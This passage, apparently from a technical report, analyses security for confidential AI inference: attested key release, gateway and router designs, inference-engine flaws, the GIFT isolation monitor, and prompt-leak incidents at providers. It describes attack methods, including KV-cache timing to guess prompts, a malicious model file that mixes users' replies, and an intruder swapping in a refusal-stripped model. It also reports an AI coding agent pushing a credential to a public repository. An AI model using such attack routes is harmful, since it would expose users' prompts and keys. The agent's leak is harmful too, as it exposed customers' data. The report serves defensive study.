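NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a breach of a service that did use confidential computing. On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, to run code on one of the company's inference servers. NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed the requests that server was processing, "including requests running in confidential mode". The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the confidential hardware.

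Other measures would have limited the damage in Microsoft's cases:

- Kestra's attackers reached other containers through the machine's container software. A separate VM for each pod would have left them no neighbours to search.
- RAGFlow's attackers changed files that the application loads at startup. If the VM had started each time from a read-only, measured image, a restart would have removed the change.
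- For gateways, Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved services. It also recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, and keeping the providers' keys in a secret store.

A secret store doesn't stop a hijacked gateway from fetching the keys, because the gateway needs access to them to work.

### Who can edit the release policy

An ordinary key service checks the requester's identity before releasing a key. On Kubernetes, a pod presents an identity issued by the control plane, and the key service returns the keys that identity is allowed to access. A hostile control plane can therefore obtain a key by issuing an authorized identity to a malicious pod.

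Attested release also checks what is running. The two rules look roughly like this:

ordinary: release if identity ∈ permitted identities

attested: release if measurement ∈ approved measurements and firmware ≥ minimum version

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* says that the company's C8s now supports the second kind. Because a node's launch measurement doesn't distinguish between its pods, the company added an identity for each workload. A pod that runs the approved image with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key. If this works as described, it fixes a gap in the original design, which didn't check the start command before releasing a key.

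Somebody still has to maintain the list of approved measurements, and a thief who can edit it can add the measurement of a VM that copies the weights out. The hardware's report on that VM is accurate and matches the list, so the key service releases the key. A thief who steals a build-signing key can sign such a VM and get the key wherever the policy accepts any image with a valid signature.

C8s includes a build system that runs in protected hardware and produces a signed record of which source code went into an image. The record would expose a build server that secretly adds code. It wouldn't stop an authorised developer, or someone using that developer's account, from putting malicious code into the source.

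#### Requiring several approvers

An operator can require two of three people to approve any change to the policy. If an attacker has a probability *p* of compromising each of them, independently of the others, the probability of getting at least two is

P = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 5%, P is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single approver. But this holds only if the approvers are compromised independently. If one cloud administrator can reset the passwords of all three approvers, an attacker needs to compromise only that administrator.

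NVIDIA's trust model separates the roles similarly. The authority that manages key release has no administrative access to hosts or VMs by default, and the platform's operator has no access to model keys. Neither can both approve a malicious image and run it unless they work together.

A public log of approved builds, like Apple's, can't prevent a bad approval, but it leaves a record that outsiders can find.

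#### Running the key service in a confidential VM

The key service can run in a confidential VM and prove which software it runs. This protects the service from its host and lets a customer check that it applies the published policy. Asad and colleagues explain that C8s does this in one of two ways.

When C8s is used in the recommended way, its certificate service passes on only ciphertext, so an attacker who takes it over never sees the key. The owner's key service also verifies the pod's report independently and can refuse to release the key.

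In the alternative, the certificate service fetches the unencrypted key and passes it on. This is for owners whose key service can't encrypt a key for an outside machine, a limitation that Asad and colleagues say is common among cloud providers' products. An intruder in the certificate service can read every key that passes through until somebody notices, but not keys sent before the break-in.

In both arrangements, anyone who steals the certificate service's signing key can issue false certificates and impersonate approved pods to the rest of the cluster. Running the service in a confidential VM makes the key harder to steal, but a bug in the service would expose it, just as the bug in SGLang exposed NEAR AI's requests.

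### What a stolen cloud account yields

Credential leaks are common. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an AI coding agent at the inference provider Together AI pushed a credential to a public code repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026, then tested secrets found in them.

The samples were in storage, so a confidential VM around the model wouldn't have protected them. What a thief can do with full administrator rights depends on where the operator keeps the key policy:

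| What the thief tries | Ordinary VMs | Confidential VMs, key policy in the same account | Confidential VMs, key policy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a server's disk | Reads weights and logs | Gets ciphertext, then changes the policy and fetches the key | Gets only ciphertext |
| Start an altered VM | The VM receives the model key | The VM receives the key after the thief approves its measurement | The VM starts without the key |
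| Run commands through a management agent in the VM | Succeeds | Succeeds if the approved image contains such an agent | Succeeds if the approved image contains such an agent |
| Download stored prompts | Succeeds | Succeeds | Gets only ciphertext if the VM encrypted them first |
| Redirect users to another server | Reads prompts | Reads prompts unless the user's software checks attestation | Reads prompts unless the user's software checks attestation |
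| Delete the machines | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last two columns assume that the guest encrypts its own disk. They differ only because of the key policy. An operator who buys confidential VMs but manages the keys from the same account therefore gains little protection against this thief.

Cloud providers offer management agents, which are easy to overlook. These programs run inside a VM and let the account's administrators send it commands. On a confidential VM, those commands run on decrypted memory, as a shell in a pod does. The operator has to leave the agent out of the image, and the measurement lets others confirm that it is absent.

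The audit view's limits on provider staff don't apply to this thief, who logs in as the customer. The hardware view does better, but only if the account's administrators can't edit the release policy. If they can't, confidential computing also stops a thief who tries to rewrite that policy, a case the earlier table left open.

Keeping the key service elsewhere has drawbacks. If it goes down, new VMs can't start serving. If the approvers lose their credentials, the operator can't approve a new version of the engine, even to fix a security flaw.

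### Routing prompts without reading them

The LiteLLM break-in is a reason to use gateways that never hold prompts in plain text. By default, C8s runs its gateway in a confidential VM, where it briefly decrypts each request and re-encrypts it for the pod. The VM protects prompts from the host, but not from an intruder who exploits a bug in the gateway.

C8s also has an optional router that can't read requests:

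1. The user's software gets a signed list of the public keys of a pool of attested pods.
2. It encrypts the prompt once, with a new random key.
3. It encrypts that random key separately for each pod in the pool, and adds each pod's hostname in plain text.
4. The router reads the hostnames and forwards the whole message to one of the pods.
5. The pod uses its private key to recover the random key, decrypts the prompt, and encrypts the reply for the user.

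Any pod in the pool can answer, so the user's software doesn't have to start again when one of them fails. Each recipient adds about 64 bytes, so the extra data for *n* pods is roughly

size = 64*n* bytes

A pool of 100 pods adds 6.4 kilobytes to every request, which is negligible for most connections. A pool of 1,000 would add 64 kilobytes, several times the size of a 2,000-word prompt. The user's software can choose a smaller group of pods instead.

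Encrypting requests for a pool also means that any pod's private key can decrypt all of them, including those that another pod answered. An attacker who steals one key and can record the encrypted traffic could therefore read far more than one machine's share. *OpenPcc* avoids this by encrypting each request for a single inference machine, so breaking into one machine exposes only the requests sent there. Its gateway stores copies of the machines' attestation results but no decryption keys.

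Both designs make the signed information about the machines a target. In C8s, an attacker who takes over the certificate service could add their own public key to the list, and the user's software would then encrypt the prompts for the attacker too.

A router that can't read prompts can't filter harmful requests or send a prompt to the pod that has already processed the same opening text. The pod has to do the filtering, and the service loses some of the speed from caching unless the user's software asks for the same pod each time. LiteLLM forwards requests to outside companies, so encrypted routing would work there only if those companies offered attested machines.

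### Flaws in the inference engine

Once a prompt has passed the gateway unread, the inference engine still has to process it, normally as plain text inside the confidential VM.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 31 vLLM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and seven for Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. One vLLM flaw (CVE-2025-24357) lets a malicious model file run code, and another lets an attacker run code through a service vLLM uses for communication. In Triton, researchers found a way to run code without logging in.

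These counts are a poor guide to which engine is safer. TensorFlow, an older machine-learning library, has 439 entries, which may reflect its age and the number of people searching it for flaws. The size of the code is more informative. With its dependencies, vLLM has 3.6 million lines, and its developers made about 7,500 changes in a year, so an audit of one version soon goes out of date.

#### Users who leak to one another

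An engine processes many users' requests together, so one user's data can end up in another user's reply even without an attacker. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other users' conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

A shared KV cache can also leak prompts through timing. If the engine has already processed the opening of one user's prompt, it can respond faster to another user's prompt that starts the same way. An attacker can therefore guess a prompt one token at a time and use the delay to check each guess. With 100 plausible choices for each of ten unknown tokens, this takes at most 1,000 attempts, compared with up to 100¹⁰ for guessing all ten at once. Many engines match cached text only in blocks of several tokens, which makes the attack harder because the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly.

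Memory encryption doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker is a user who sends ordinary requests. The operator can instead give each user a separate cache, which still speeds up that user's own conversation. OpenPcc goes further and erases the cache before each reply leaves the machine, so it has to process the earlier conversation again at every turn.

An attacker who controls the engine can deliberately mix users' data. Shi and colleagues used the malicious-model flaw in an old version of vLLM to change the function that tells the GPU which cache blocks belong to which request. When they sent two prompts at once, one from "Alice" and one from "Bob", both replies began "Hello, Alice!". Every program on the GPU was genuine and only its inputs were wrong, so checking the GPU's software would not have revealed the attack.

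#### GIFT

Shi and colleagues built GIFT to keep users apart even when an attacker controls the engine. It relies on the fact that vLLM mostly decides where data should go and when the GPU should process them. It rarely needs to know what the data say, so it can handle ciphertext:

1. The user's device tokenizes the prompt and encrypts each token with a key that belongs to that user. A random number in each encrypted token makes identical tokens look different.
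2. vLLM schedules the encrypted request as usual.
3. A small program called the monitor has sole control of the GPU. It decrypts the tokens, copies them to GPU memory and records who owns each region.
4. Before the GPU runs a program, the monitor works out who will own the result. If the inputs belong to two different users, it refuses to start the program.
5. The monitor encrypts the output with its owner's key before returning it to vLLM.

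The attack on Alice and Bob would fail at the fourth step, because Bob's request would read a cache block that belongs to Alice.

Tracking the owner of every number in GPU memory would be too slow, so the team worked out in advance how ownership passes through the programs. This is possible because each user's data usually fill whole rows or blocks, and the programs behave predictably. For one simple program that processes *B* rows of *H* numbers, this reduces the work from 7 × *B* × *H* operations to 2 × *B* + 1. With 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of more than 1.1 million. The CPU does these operations while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

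The basic version trusts the host. A second version, GIFT-CC, puts the monitor in a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode and leaves vLLM outside. The team tested both versions on vLLM and on DistServe, a research system that separates prefill from decoding:

| Comparison | GPU | Most throughput lost, vLLM | Most throughput lost, DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT and the ordinary engine | A800 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
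| GIFT-CC and the ordinary engine | H100 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC and the same engine in a confidential VM | H100 | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The loss reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens for the model to check. Most of that loss came from NVIDIA's confidential mode, since GIFT-CC lost at most 2.1% compared with an engine already running in a confidential VM.

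If the engine runs outside the boundary, a flaw like the one at NEAR AI would give an attacker only encrypted tokens. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code and accepts 32 kinds of request, so it is much easier to audit than vLLM. But it depends on a Linux kernel of about a million lines and on NVIDIA's driver and closed-source CUDA software.

Tokenizing on the user's device also protects the prompt from TDXRay. Each region has one owner, so one user's request can't reuse another's cache. This should stop the timing attack on shared caches, although Shi and colleagues make no claims about side channels.

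The GIFT-CC tests used a single H100 and left out the largest models, with 66 and 72 billion parameters. The team's library covers 29 families of GPU programs, and developers have to help write the rules for any new one. An engine that needs to read or change text on the CPU would have to hand that work to the monitor.

Shi and colleagues also leave out the correctness of the replies, assuming that users would notice seriously wrong ones. One incident makes that assumption look doubtful. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced a model on the company's service with a copy modified to remove refusals. The copy answered requests for about 53 hours. It did as well as the original on tests of ability, but on one set of 100 harmful prompts it refused only 1, compared with 98 for the original.

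A user asking ordinary questions would have had no reason to suspect anything. A program that checked the weights' hash before loading them would have rejected the copy.

### Promises not to keep prompts

An application can also give prompts away on purpose or through careless logging. Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services to test how well providers protected them. Each prompt contained fake passwords or keys that appeared nowhere else, so any attempt to use one revealed which prompt somebody had read.

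Intruders got into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest intrusion to mid-July. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, the intruders at one provider took every test prompt sent during several short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero retention.

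The same summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes two other ways in which prompts escaped:

- On a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request, sellers could switch on logging and read customers' prompts. The sellers whom Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.
- A Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as private.

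The Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had collected web addresses from some forwarded requests and opened some of those addresses. It has switched this off on the routes it identified, and says that in the requests it checked, it found no other disclosure of prompts or replies to outsiders.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, removed three of those providers after the findings. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

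The method can prove that somebody read a prompt, but a provider that secretly stores prompts and never tries the fake keys would still pass the test.

Confidential computing could make a promise about logging easier to check, because outsiders can search published and attested software for code that saves prompts. Kerner reports that this is part of the purpose of Cohere's planned release. Publishing the software doesn't help against an intruder who runs new code after launch. A request may also pass through several companies before it reaches the attested machine, and each can read the prompt unless the user's software has encrypted it for that machine.

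The events of November don't show that providers with confidential hardware did better. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) tentatively identifies the three removed providers as AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala runs models only on confidential hardware, and such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. One company is too small a sample for a comparison, and its removal from OpenRouter doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware's protection.
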